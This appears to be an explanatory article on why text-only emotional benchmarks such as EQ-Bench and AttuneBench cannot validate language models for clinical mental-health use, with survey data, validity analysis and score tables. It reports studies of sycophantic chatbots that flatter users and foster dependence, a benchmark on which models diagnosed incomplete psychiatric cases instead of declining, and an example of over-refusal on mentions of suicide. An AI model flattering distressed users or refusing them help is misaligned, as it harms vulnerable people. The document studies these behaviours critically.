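# Why text-only emotional benchmarks cannot validate language models for clinical mental-health use, and what safety review should accompany them

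## What do emotional benchmarks measure, and what is clinical validation?

An emotional benchmark is a standard test that scores how well a language model recognises, understands or responds to emotion. Researchers have published such tests since about 2023. Many are text-only, meaning the model works from written words alone, without voice, face, posture or the timing of replies. In medicine, clinical validation means evidence that a product does what its maker claims, safely, in the patients and setting its maker intends.

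Suppose a developer has a model with a high score on an emotional benchmark and wants to offer it to people with depression. Roughly speaking, the developer can conclude that the model does well at the kind of task in the test. The score may have very little bearing on whether people with depression will be better off, or at least no worse off, for using the product.

Many people already discuss their problems with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. In it, 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental-health advice, equivalent to about 8.2 million people, and 63.3% of those users had told nobody. About the same share of respondents (19.8%) had received counselling from a professional. RAND, which ran this survey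 and a similar earlier one, puts chatbot use in the earlier survey at 13.1% in its press release *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). RAND describes the surveys as a year apart, but the gap was closer to nine months, because Psychiatric News' *More than one in eight U.S. youth use AI chatbots* dates the earlier one to February and March 2025.

Adults do the same, though less often. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had used AI for mental-health information or advice in the past year. The figure was 28% among those under 30, and 30% among the uninsured against 14% among the insured. People in the worst state seem to be the likeliest to ask. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used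 generative AI had sought help with their mental health from it, and almost half of those in severe psychological distress had. (That study counts only people who use AI at all, so its figures run higher than KFF's.)

### Emotional intelligence and the tests for it

The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer defined emotional intelligence in 1990 as the ability to monitor feelings, tell them apart and use them to guide thought and action. In 1997 they divided it into four branches: perceiving, using, understanding and managing emotions. Paech (2023) describes the perceiving branch as non-verbal in *EQ-Bench*, one of the first emotional benchmarks for language models. A text-only test therefore cannot measure that branch. Paech limited EQ-Bench to understanding because that branch best suits a model that has only text to work with.

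The oldest format is the scenario question, which psychologists developed for people long before anyone used it to test chatbots. In one item from a standard test, paraphrased roughly, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The test's makers derived the correct answer (presumably relief) from a theory of which situations produce which emotions. Other items are about managing emotion. In one, the test-taker picks the most effective action for someone who knows no one at a new job.

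Language models do well on these tests. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five of them to six models, ten times each, in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81% correct, against 56% for people. The human figure comes from the samples the tests' makers first used to try them out, which were mostly undergraduates and university staff, plus one group of paid online workers, so it doesn't measure how a psychiatric nurse would do. The choice of tests also matters because one of the test batteries has a part on recognising emotion from non-verbal cues, which Schlegel and colleagues left out. They used only its parts on regulating one's own emotions and managing other people's.

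*EmoBench* (2024) brought the scenario format to language models on a larger scale. Its questions test emotional understanding and "emotional application", which means choosing the best way out of an emotional dilemma. In one dilemma, a family member asks you for money when you are short of it yourself. The survey *Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the benchmark has 400 hand-written questions, in English and Chinese.

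EQ-Bench uses a different format, the intensity rating. The model reads a short dialogue and rates how strongly a character feels each of four emotions, from 0 to 10. In the sample item Brandon, a critic, tells Cecilia that art is not for the faint-hearted, and Cecilia ends the dialogue by accusing Brandon of dissecting it like a corpse. How offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive does Brandon feel at the end? The scoring goes like this:

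- Take the model's four ratings, say 6, 0, 7 and 7, and scale them so that they add up to 10. They become 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5.
- Compare them with the reference answer, which is 1, 0, 4 and 5. The differences are 2, 0, 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 4.
- Subtract that sum from 10. The model scores 6 on this item.

The final score is an average over 60 such items, scaled so that random answers would earn 0 and perfect agreement with the reference answers would earn 100. The best model of late 2023, a version of GPT-4, scored 62.5. GPT-4 also wrote the dialogues, and the test's creators chose the reference answers. Because Brandon is fictional, those answers could not be checked against what a real person felt.

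EQ-Bench and EmoBench are now outdated, as are the models on their leaderboards. Both benchmarks still matter because later tests either reuse their designs or were designed to differ from them.

In response, some tests score what the model writes instead of what it picks. In a single-reply test, the model answers one message, and raters or another model score the answer. The message might be "I failed the exam again and I can't face telling my parents", with marks for naming the disappointment and for not rushing to advice. Schlegel and colleagues mention an early result of this kind, in which raters scored ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions in an online forum higher for quality and empathy than physicians' answers. In a whole-conversation test, the same student might write ten messages, play down the trouble in the third and return to it in the eighth, and the model would have to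 follow these changes. AttuneBench, which the next section discusses, is a whole-conversation test.

Some newer benchmarks, such as *EmoBench-M* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), test multimodal models, which take in more than written words. The three parts of *EmoBench-M* cover basic emotion recognition, emotion in conversation and socially complex emotion.

### Four claims that a developer might make

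A developer who puts a chatbot in front of people with depression makes at least four claims, openly or by implication:

- the model reads emotion;
- users like its replies;
- it acts safely in a crisis;
- it improves health.

Each of these qualities needs its own evidence, because a software product can have one without the others. They are easy to conflate because they tend to occur together in a good therapist.

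A score on an emotional benchmark is direct evidence of how well a model reads emotion, within the limits of the test's format. If the test includes replies that people have rated, the score is also some evidence of whether users will like the model's replies.

Plenty of survey data already show that users like chatbots' mental-health advice, but this is weak evidence of clinical benefit. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of young users called the advice somewhat or very helpful. RAND reports the researchers' warning that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter rather than the quality of the guidance. KFF found that 85% of adults who had used AI for mental health were at least somewhat satisfied, but only 42% had followed up with a mental-health professional. The general public is much less convinced. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*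 (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults. On depression, 36% said that chatbots do more to hurt the people who use them, 17% said they do more to help, and 33% were not sure. These are opinions, not measurements of anyone's depression, and the users' opinions come from people who chose to use chatbots.

Safety in a crisis is harder to test, partly because crises are rare. A user who writes about wanting to die may turn up once in many hundreds of conversations, and one bad reply to that user can outweigh all the good ones. An average score over 60 scenes of everyday conflict cannot detect such a failure. Safety in a crisis also depends less on recognizing emotions than on whether the chatbot asks directly about danger, gives the number of a crisis line, and urges the person to contact someone who can be with them.

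Showing that a product improves users' health requires clinical trials, which measure symptoms before and after use and compare people who had the product with similar people who did not. The comparison is necessary because many depressive episodes end on their own.

Clinical validation covers the claims about crisis and health for a stated intended use, which is a written account of what the product is for, who may use it and who may not. Developers can easily overlook that validation applies to the whole product, whereas an emotional benchmark scores only the model. The product includes the model, its instructions, its filters, its memory of past sessions and whatever happens when it flags an emergency. If the instructions change, the published score stays on the leaderboard even though patients are now using a different product.

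### How to tell whether a test measures what its name promises

Psychologists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, so they developed ways to check whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. The degree to which it does is called construct validity. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly skip this check and report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself. Kearns points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics, and not much about how it does on a mathematics benchmark.

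Four kinds of validity matter most here.

- Content validity: the test covers all the important parts of the quality. A test made up of quarrels between fictional characters covers little of what a person with depression might write at three in the morning.
- Convergent validity: scores agree with scores from other tests of the same quality. Two emotional benchmarks should put the same models in much the same order.
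- Discriminant validity: scores agree less well with tests of something else. An emotional benchmark should not simply reproduce the ranking from a general-knowledge exam.
- Criterion validity: scores predict an outcome that matters outside the test. Products built on higher-scoring models should miss fewer crises, or leave more of their users less depressed.

EQ-Bench, for example, covers only one of the four branches in its content. Its results also conflict with those of SECEU, the slightly older test whose question format Paech adapted. Curie, an early and weak OpenAI model, scored above the human average on SECEU and within 2.6% of the far stronger GPT-3.5. On EQ-Bench, Curie scored 9.3 and GPT-3.5 nearly 50. Both tests are meant to measure emotional understanding through intensity ratings, so at least one must have measured Curie inaccurately. Paech plausibly blames SECEU's design,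 but a developer who had seen only the SECEU result could not have known there was a problem.

The discriminant evidence is more striking, because EQ-Bench scores correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of some 14,000 questions across many fields. One score therefore accounts for about 94% of the variation in the other. Paech had expected a close match and considered it a merit, since it suggested that a short emotional test can stand in for a long general one. For someone choosing a model for depressed patients, it is more of a warning that the emotional score may mostly measure the same general ability as MMLU.

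The 0.97 correlation does not prove, however, that emotional understanding in models is nothing but general ability. The models compared ranged from weak to the best then available, and almost any two sensible tests will agree over so wide a range. Kearns found that model size predicts benchmark performance so strongly that statistical attempts to extract separate abilities tend to recover size instead. A better test would compare models of similar strength to see whether some are reliably better with feelings. EQ-Bench's correlations are also with other tests of models, so establishing criterion validity for clinical use would take a different kind of study, one that compares scores with patient outcomes.

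### Is the problem peculiar to emotional benchmarks?

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed benchmarks for language models in general. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences from 2018 to 2024, selected 445 by keyword, automated screening and manual review, and had 29 experts code them. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether one model's lead over another was real or due to chance.

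Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. That count is generous because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. The percentages are approximate because agreement between two reviewers coding the same paper was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out medical journals, where a clinician-built test might well appear. Still, the review suggests that published benchmarks have not normally passed the checks required of a psychological test.

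Bean and colleagues looked at what benchmark papers report, whereas Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran the benchmarks themselves. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety concepts such as bias and refusal. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores bunched together and four because of formatting problems, and analysed the other 48. Each benchmark ranks the models, and the rankings should match more closely when two benchmarks measure the same thing than when they measure different things.

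Among capability benchmarks, reasoning tests ranked models about as similarly to knowledge tests as to one another, so the two labels did not identify distinct abilities. By contrast, pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias, refusal or unsafe-content detection, often had correlations near zero or below it. A model could rank high on one refusal test and low on another. Desai and colleagues do not call this poor benchmark design, since safety may consist of several loosely related things. If it does, a buyer learns very little from hearing that a model "scores well on safety" without knowing which kind of safety was tested.

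Models that scored high on refusing harmful requests tended to score low on tests of over-refusal, which penalise a model for refusing harmless ones. This matters for mental health because a chatbot that refuses to continue any conversation containing the word "suicide" could score very well on the first kind of test while failing the people who most need an answer.

Desai and colleagues also asked whether a shared concept or a shared score format better predicted that two benchmarks would agree. Format was the better predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138. When they reduced format to whether a model judge (a language model that marks other models' answers) did the marking, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of shared concept disappeared. Free-text replies to people in distress have no answer key, so a model judge is the cheap way to mark them. Two emotional benchmarks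 marked this way may agree about which chatbot is the most empathetic partly because they share a method of marking.

That last step is an inference, because none of the eleven concepts in the study was emotional understanding. Desai and colleagues also left out benchmarks that need human raters or more than one turn of conversation, which excludes some of the most realistic emotional tests. But the general pattern held when they analysed older and newer models separately, so it is unlikely to be specific to one generation.

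A lead of a point or two on an emotional leaderboard may not help a developer choose between two leading models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning the top models' scores were so close that small gaps between them meant little.

Some of this is easy to fix. Desai and colleagues have released their scores, so the maker of a new emotional benchmark could run it on a subset of the same models and check whether its scores agree with those from similar benchmarks and differ from those on a reasoning test. Criterion validity cannot be checked this way because it requires patient outcomes.

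## What does a high score on a realistic emotional benchmark establish?

EQ-Bench's characters are fictional, so nobody could ask them how they felt. AttuneBench, released in May 2026, uses conversations held by real people, who then recorded what they had felt and what they had wanted from each reply. It is about as strong a case as text-only testing has. If a high AttuneBench score cannot show that a model is safe for people with depression, a high score on an older and simpler test is unlikely to.

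### How AttuneBench works

For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) recruited eleven adults in the United States, all native English speakers, and paid them $20 an hour plus a bonus for every ten conversations. The participants held 200 conversations in total. For each one, the software picked one of 50 topics at random and connected the participant to one of eight chatbots without revealing which. The topics were everyday ones in ten categories: politics, money, work or school, religion, family, friends, romantic relationships, physical health, entertainment and hobbies. Participants could ask for another topic if they found one distressing.

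A session went roughly like this:

1. The participant rates their current mood on 20 words such as "inspired", "nervous" and "ashamed", each from 1 to 7. The words come from a standard psychological questionnaire, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule.
2. They chat for at least five exchanges. When a feeling changes or becomes strong, they can tag the message with one of the 20 words and a strength.
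3. They rate the 20 words again and answer a few questions about the whole conversation, such as what they had wanted from it and how well the replies fitted.
4. They go back through the chatbot's replies and answer at least ten yes/no questions about each. ("Did the model ask a follow-up question?" is one.) They answer every question twice, once for what the reply did and once for what they would have preferred.
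5. The chatbot uses those answers to write a second version of its reply, and the participant writes a third. The participant then compares the three versions in pairs and says which they prefer.

This labelling is hard work, so the conversations are short, with a median of six exchanges and a maximum of eleven. The company Pareto built the benchmark with Thoughtful Lab, and its announcement, *Introducing AttuneBench*, reports more than 50,000 labels in total.

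To score a new model, a developer has it read the 200 transcripts one turn at a time and predict the participant's emotion tags, two sets of yes/no answers and order of preference among the three replies. After the last turn, the model predicts the participant's second set of mood ratings and verdict on the conversation.

The model under test never talks to anyone. It drafts its own reply at each turn, and a model judge marks the drafts. Lubrano and colleagues treat these marks as supplementary and leave them out of the headline score because they come from a single judge (Mistral Large, which is also one of the models tested). The headline score therefore measures how well a model predicts people's reactions to another chatbot's replies. It does not show how people would react to the model's own replies, let alone whether those replies would be safe.

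### The composite score, worked through

The headline number is a composite score, a weighted sum of several separate measures:

composite = 100 × (0.24*E* + 0.49*V* + 0.27*H*)

- *E* is for emotion tracking. It averages two scores for predicting the participant's tags. One gives credit only for the exact word. The other gives partial credit for a near miss, such as "jittery" for "nervous".
- *V* is for evaluating replies. It averages three accuracies: whether a reply did a certain thing, whether the participant wanted it to, and which of two replies the participant preferred. The last of these is called pairwise accuracy, and guessing would earn 0.5.
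- *H* is for the conversation as a whole. It averages scores for predicting the participant's mood afterwards, their ratings of the chatbot on the four branches of emotional intelligence, and their answers to the conversation-wide questions.

Take Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's Claude models, which had the highest composite.

- Its two emotion scores were 0.138 and 0.250, so *E* is 0.194. Multiplied by 24, that gives 4.7 points.
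- Its three accuracies were 0.844, 0.774 and 0.637, so *V* is 0.752. Multiplied by 49, that gives 36.8 points.
- Its published composite is 54.3, which leaves 12.8 points for *H* and implies that *H* was about 0.47.

The weights are a misleading guide to what separates one model from another. Emotion tracking carries 24% of the weight, but the models were about equally poor at it, so the gap between the best and the worst changes the composite by only 0.6 of a point. The gap in pairwise accuracy changes it by 3.2 points, and the gap in *H* by about 2.5. When two models have different composites, it is usually because one is better at guessing which reply people prefer or how they would sum up the conversation, and very little of the difference comes from reading feelings more accurately.

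### What eleven models scored

Lubrano and colleagues tested eleven models, most of them current in the spring of 2026. The composites ran from 50.1 to 54.3. In 20 of the 55 possible pairings the difference was too small to be reliable, and the ranking is better read as three rough tiers. Six of the eleven show the pattern:

| Model | Composite | Picks the preferred reply | Predicts which behaviours the user wanted | Tracks emotion (with partial credit) |
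|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 54.3 | 0.637 | 0.774 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.7 | 0.538 | 0.821 | 0.261 |
| Opus 4.7 | 53.6 | 0.646 | 0.767 | 0.255 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.9 | 0.503 | 0.818 | 0.278 |
| Mistral Large | 51.8 | 0.517 | 0.827 | 0.227 |
| Grok 4 | 50.1 | 0.461 | 0.779 | 0.269 |

A different model leads each column. Of the eleven models, Opus 4.7 was the best at picking the preferred reply and the worst at predicting which behaviours the user wanted, even though the two tasks sound similar.

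Opus 4.7 had the best pairwise accuracy, 0.646, which means it picked the reply the participant preferred in about two pairs out of three. On a scale where +1 is the participant's order of the three replies and −1 is its reverse, five of the eleven models averaged below zero. Two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.015) and Sonnet 4.6 (−0.030), did about as well as guessing. The other three, GPT-5.4, Qwen 2.5 72B and Grok 4, scored between −0.12 and −0.14, so they slightly favoured the replies participants liked less.

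All eleven models were 3 to 8 percentage points better at identifying what a reply had done than what the participant had wanted.

Lubrano and colleagues conclude that the measures are largely independent. Across all 2,200 combinations of model and conversation, pairwise accuracy correlated at −0.04 with emotion tracking and at −0.10 with predicting wanted behaviours. Noise probably explains some of this, because each score comes from only six exchanges, and noisy scores correlate weakly even when the underlying abilities are related. But the measures also diverge when each model's scores are averaged over all 200 conversations, as the table shows, and noise explains that less well.

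A composite score can also hide a total failure. Participants who gave a conversation one of the two lowest ratings said what had felt off, for instance that the chatbot had misread their feelings or given advice they didn't want. Sonnet 4.6 never predicted the answer, and Opus 4.7 scored 0.0003. (A formatting fault may be the cause, since Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, from the same company, did not have the problem.) Failing this item lowers a model's score by at most 2.25 points out of 100, and Opus 4.7 still came third. Failing to notice what has gone wrong is serious in a product that people use when they are distressed.

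### How well do people do?

A score of 0.646 is hard to judge without knowing how well people do at the same task. Lubrano and colleagues asked three people to make the predictions for seven of the conversations. They picked the preferred reply 50%, 63% and 72% of the time, while the eleven models averaged 54% on the same seven. Taking the best model for each conversation raises the models' figure to 66.5%, but this favors the models because nobody can know in advance which will do best. When tagging emotions with the exact word, the three people scored between 0.17 and 0.19. The best model scored 0.14, though over all 200 conversations.

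So people are not very good at this either. By chance, one of the three had been the participant in one of the seven conversations, and when they predicted their own preferences a few weeks later, they got 60% of the pairs right. This is a single case, but it suggests that the preferences are unstable and that even a perfect reader of emotions would score well below 1. A pairwise accuracy of 0.646 may therefore be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

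The preferences also come from only eleven people, who contributed between 2 and 50 conversations each. Three of them account for 128 of the 200 conversations. The Opus models' lead at picking replies holds up fairly well within individuals, since an Opus model came first for seven participants. For the other four, the best model was GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or MiMo v2 Pro. A developer whose users resemble those four would do better to ignore the overall ranking.

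### A second study finds the same split

If these abilities are separate, they should also appear separate in a test with different questions and different models. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test of nine leading models from 2025, with 480 items in both English and Chinese.

The items fall into three groups. In the perception items, the model names the emotion in a passage, which the speaker may express openly or hide behind politeness or sarcasm. In the cognition items, it predicts how someone will feel, chooses the most tactful course of action, or grades the severity of a crisis. In the interaction items, it writes replies to people with troubles, and evaluators compare these replies with those of other models. Lv and colleagues turned these comparisons into Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players.

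GPT-5 ranked second of nine models on perception and cognition combined in both English and Chinese, but on interaction it ranked eighth in English and last in Chinese. Kimi-k2, a Chinese model, ranked sixth on perception and cognition in English and first on interaction. When evaluators compared the two in English and had a preference, they chose GPT-5 about 1.4% of the time.

In one item, a woman describes cooking a candlelit anniversary dinner for her husband, who came home late with no gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options. Evaluators understandably preferred the response from Doubao, a Chinese model, which put into words the hurt she had only implied.

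In English, GPT-5 came last for matching the user's tone and for sounding natural, but second for the quality of its coping suggestions. Someone who looked only at the overall interaction rating would conclude that GPT-5 was a poor choice for a distressed user and miss the strength of its practical advice.

The crisis items are the closest either study comes to a safety test. The model reads a case and assigns it to one of five levels of suicide risk. Accuracy ranged from 34% (GLM-4.5) to 77% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), both in Chinese. Kimi-k2, the favourite in English, got 52% of the English cases right. Most models tended to overestimate the risk when a case contained mixed signals, such as frustration with work alongside pleasure at a coming holiday, so not all the errors were missed emergencies.

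In the published scores for the nine models, accuracy at naming openly expressed emotions correlates at about 0.8 with accuracy on the crisis items, in both languages. The interaction rating correlates with crisis accuracy at about −0.1. Nine models is a small sample, and some of the agreement between the two recognition tasks may come from their shared format of fixed answers to written cases. Still, a model's skill at reading emotion seems to provide some information about safety, at least about whether it can grade a crisis in a written case, whereas its interaction rating seems to provide none.

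AttuneBench's composite is problematic as a safety measure because its ranking depends heavily on guessing preferences and barely on tracking emotions.

### From the score to safety

Lubrano and colleagues do not claim that AttuneBench measures safety. The following are reasons a developer cannot draw a conclusion about safety from it, not faults in their work.

None of the ten topic headings is mental health. A participant might have brought up depression under work or family, but the study's sensible precautions made a crisis less likely: participants learned beforehand that the chatbot was not a therapy tool, and they could change a distressing topic. Only two of the 36 yes/no questions concern risk: whether the reply identified signs of risk, and whether it gave appropriate safety or emergency information when needed. Even if these two came up as often as the rest, a model that got both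 wrong every time would lose less than two points from its composite score.

The conversations are also much shorter than many that people have when they are upset. Nine of the eleven models became less accurate at describing what replies did as a conversation went on. Across all eleven, accuracy fell from 86.6% in the first third to 83.2% in the last. This drop is modest, but it occurred within about six exchanges, and we can't tell from the data what happens after sixty. The transcripts also leave out voice and facial expression. Emotion tracking was markedly worse for participants who reported a mental-health diagnosis.

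**Agreement with other tests.** Only one model, Grok 4, appears in both AttuneBench and the test by Lv and colleagues, so we can't tell whether the two tests would rank models in the same order. AttuneBench seems to have better discriminant validity than EQ-Bench, whose scores Paech found to be nearly interchangeable with those of a general-knowledge exam. AttuneBench's composite score is higher for Qwen 2.5 72B, a 2024 model, than for GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4, which would be surprising if the composite only measured general ability. But this result might also mean that the composite is noisy.

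**Prediction of outcomes.** AttuneBench includes no health outcome. It records participants' moods before and after they talked to a chatbot, and the model under test only predicts how that conversation affected them. In 40 of the 200 conversations, the participant's negative feelings rose noticeably and their positive ones did not. A model earns full credit for predicting this correctly. Nobody has checked whether models with high composite scores leave people feeling better, even briefly.

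**Older chatbots.** GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, held 119 of the 200 conversations, and the other seven chatbots were also from earlier generations than most of the models under test. In each set of three replies, the old chatbot wrote two, and the participant wrote the third while able to see both. Lubrano and colleagues found that the ranking of the tested models stayed much the same whichever chatbot had held the conversation. But the data cannot include a harmful habit that only a newer model has. They also cannot show how a user would have answered the newer model, because the next message in the transcript is always a response to the old chatbot.

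### Preferred replies and beneficial replies

The participants decide what counts as correct in AttuneBench. Pareto defends this by arguing that only the person in a conversation knows what they felt and what kind of reply they wanted. That seems right, and the approach improves on tests in which a stranger or a model decides how a character feels. But the person may not know which reply would do them good.

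Suppose someone with obsessive fears about illness asks a chatbot, for the fifth time that evening, whether a headache could be a tumour. They would probably prefer a warm assurance that it is nothing. A therapist would probably try to help them tolerate the doubt, since repeated reassurance tends to keep this kind of fear going. AttuneBench takes the person's preference as the correct answer and doesn't use clinicians' opinions, so a model that predicted the person would prefer the therapist's reply would be marked wrong.

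Three experiments suggest that what people prefer can differ in practice from what benefits them. Two of them concern sycophantic chatbots, which agree with and flatter users.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then chose which to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third under an even split. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say that it had given the most useful advice.

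That result matters for emotional benchmarks because AttuneBench's participants compare replies by answering questions that include "Which response better understands how you felt?" If flattery makes people feel understood, a test that relies on that feeling will tend to favor flattery.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, both when reading about hypothetical situations and when chatting live. The sycophantic replies also made their judgement worse and left them less inclined to act for other people's benefit.

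The third experiment lasted a month, which makes it more relevant to clinicians. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots tuned to seek a relationship with the user and chatbots tuned to avoid one. The relationship-seeking chatbots made people feel more positive in the moment, by about 2.5 percentage points, but this advantage shrank with repeated sessions. After a month there was no detectable effect on social health or on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05). The interval is narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average effect on emotional health, whether good or bad. A mood rating at the end of a single session would therefore have overstated the benefit.

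None of the three experiments used AttuneBench's data, so they cannot show whether its eleven participants rewarded flattery. This is hard to tell from the labels because none of the yes/no questions covers whether a reply agreed with the participant. But the conversations and labels are public, so clinicians could mark which of the three replies in each set was most agreeable and which they thought most helpful, then count how often participants preferred each. This would take fairly little work and would show how far preference and clinical judgement diverge in this dataset.

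Predicting what users prefer is useful, and perhaps necessary, for a good mental-health product, but it is not sufficient. A product that users dislike will not help them, because they will stop using it, and a person who feels misunderstood may stop disclosing anything important. A model that cannot tell what users want is therefore a poor candidate for supporting them.

### What the makers of benchmarks say

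Lubrano and colleagues describe AttuneBench as a diagnostic tool for research and development that is "not designed to validate models for clinical mental-health applications" or to inform deployment where safety is critical. They write that a high score indicates accurate prediction of participants' preferences in the 200 conversations, and they ask users to "pair benchmark scores with domain-specific safety review". Pareto's announcement of AttuneBench begins with the number of young adults who use chatbots for mental-health support but does not repeat this warning, so someone who reads only the announcement could easily think a high score shows that a model is suitable for that use.

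The warning closely fits the benchmark's design, and other tests published in 2026 come with similar warnings for separate reasons. This suggests that it is more than a routine legal disclaimer.

*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) is the mental-health part of HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of invented health conversations with rubrics for marking the replies. *HealthBench-Psych* cautions that its scores measure how well replies to fixed conversations meet the rubrics, and should not be taken as evidence that a model is safe or effective for mental-health support, crisis response or clinical use.

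*MENTALBENCH* (2026) tests psychiatric diagnosis on 24,750 invented cases, built from diagnostic rules that drew on psychiatric expertise. *MENTALBENCH* rules out using the benchmark for diagnosis, triage, risk assessment, treatment recommendations or anything that faces patients, even though it might seem a better test of clinical readiness than AttuneBench. The results support this caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, 62.7%. It got 94% of the clear, complete cases right, but only 15% of those where the evidence fitted two diagnoses and the correct answer was to name both.

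*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) used 1,048 real, anonymised notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Anyone who wants the data must agree not to use it for clinical diagnosis, treatment decisions or deployment. These conditions are partly meant to protect patients' privacy, so they are not quite a caution about scores, but the findings do give reason for caution about scores. Psychiatrists judged some of the notes too incomplete to support any diagnosis. Most of the nine models tested diagnosed more than 60% of those cases, even though their instructions allowed them to decline.

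### What the score is good for

AttuneBench is useful for developers improving a model or choosing between several. At early 2026 prices, a full run cost between about $8 and $324, depending on the model, so a developer can afford to repeat it whenever the model changes. Someone replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 would see the composite score barely change, from 54.3 to 53.6, but would also see that the newer model had stopped identifying what had felt off in a bad conversation. They could then investigate before users encountered the problem.

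Using it this way requires looking at the separate measures. The guide to AttuneBench's public leaderboard recommends reading across a model's whole row instead of relying on the composite score. Which measure matters most depends on the product. Emotion tracking may matter more for a journaling app that reflects feelings back to the writer, while picking the preferred reply may matter more for an app that offers choices about what to do next.

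A developer building something for people with depression can reasonably use the scores to shortlist models. A model that predicts users' wants badly probably deserves a closer look before anyone spends money on further testing. The shortlisted models have shown some skill at anticipating how eleven Americans reacted to short conversations about everyday subjects, but their safety with depressed users is still untested.

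## What is missed when only the user's words are observed?

In a mental state examination, called a mental status examination in the United States, clinicians record how a person looks, moves and speaks as well as what the person says. The psychiatrist Adolf Meyer drew up a standard outline for it in 1918, and emergency and family doctors now use it too. Text-only products and benchmarks include only the words a person types.

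### What a clinician observes

StatPearls' *Mental Status Examination*, a reference text for clinicians, divides the examination into twelve areas. Typed words cover some of them quite well. "Mood", for example, means the patient's own description of their feelings, recorded word for word. Text can also convey much of what preoccupies a person, including delusions and suicidal thoughts, and a reader can often tell from a transcript that someone's ideas no longer connect.

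Other areas mostly disappear:

- Appearance: clothing, grooming and hygiene, and whether the person looks older than they are.
- Movement: its speed, the person's gait and posture, and any restlessness.
- Speech: how much the person talks, how fast and how loudly, in what tone, and how long they take to answer.
- Affect: the feeling that the clinician reads in the person's expression, and whether it fits what they say. Someone who says they feel great while crying has what clinicians call an incongruent affect.
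- Eye contact and manner: whether the person looks at the clinician, cooperates, or seems guarded or irritable.

Clinicians connect these signs with particular conditions, though nearly all of them have other possible causes.

| Concern | Signs beyond the words | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | Slow movement; sparse, slow, quiet speech; poor grooming in severe cases | Dementia and similar disorders; a naturally quiet personality |
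| Mania | Agitated movement; rapid, plentiful speech; nobody can steer the conversation | Stimulants or other drugs; anxiety |
| Psychosis | Long delays before answers; talking to or looking at something that isn't there; holding one posture | Drugs; delirium from a physical illness |
| Suicide risk | Marked anxiety or agitation; withdrawal | Common in distressed people who are not suicidal |

Signs of psychosis are probably the hardest to detect from words alone. StatPearls notes that patients often deny their hallucinations out of fear or paranoia, so clinicians watch for patients who seem to be answering someone who isn't there.

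These links are standard clinical teaching for depression, mania and psychosis. StatPearls does not report how often each sign points to the right condition, and it cautions against diagnosing anyone from affect alone.

The figures for suicide are modest. *Suicide risk evaluations and suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* (2025) covers 153,736 US patients whose clinicians had completed a standard suicide-risk evaluation. Patients with anxiety died by suicide within 30 days at 1.8 times the rate of otherwise similar patients. For patients who reported suicidal thoughts, the ratio was 3.1, the highest for any item. Anger was associated with about half the usual risk, which a clinician relying on intuition might not expect. So even in a full clinical evaluation, some of the most useful information came from what patients said when asked.

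### One sentence, three people

Suppose three people, Maya, Tom and Ruth, each tell a clinician, "I'm fine, just tired."

Maya says it at an ordinary pace, looks up, and laughs about how little her baby sleeps. Her manner fits her words. The clinician would probably ask how she is coping, check briefly for low mood because new parents are prone to it, and keep the next appointment as planned.

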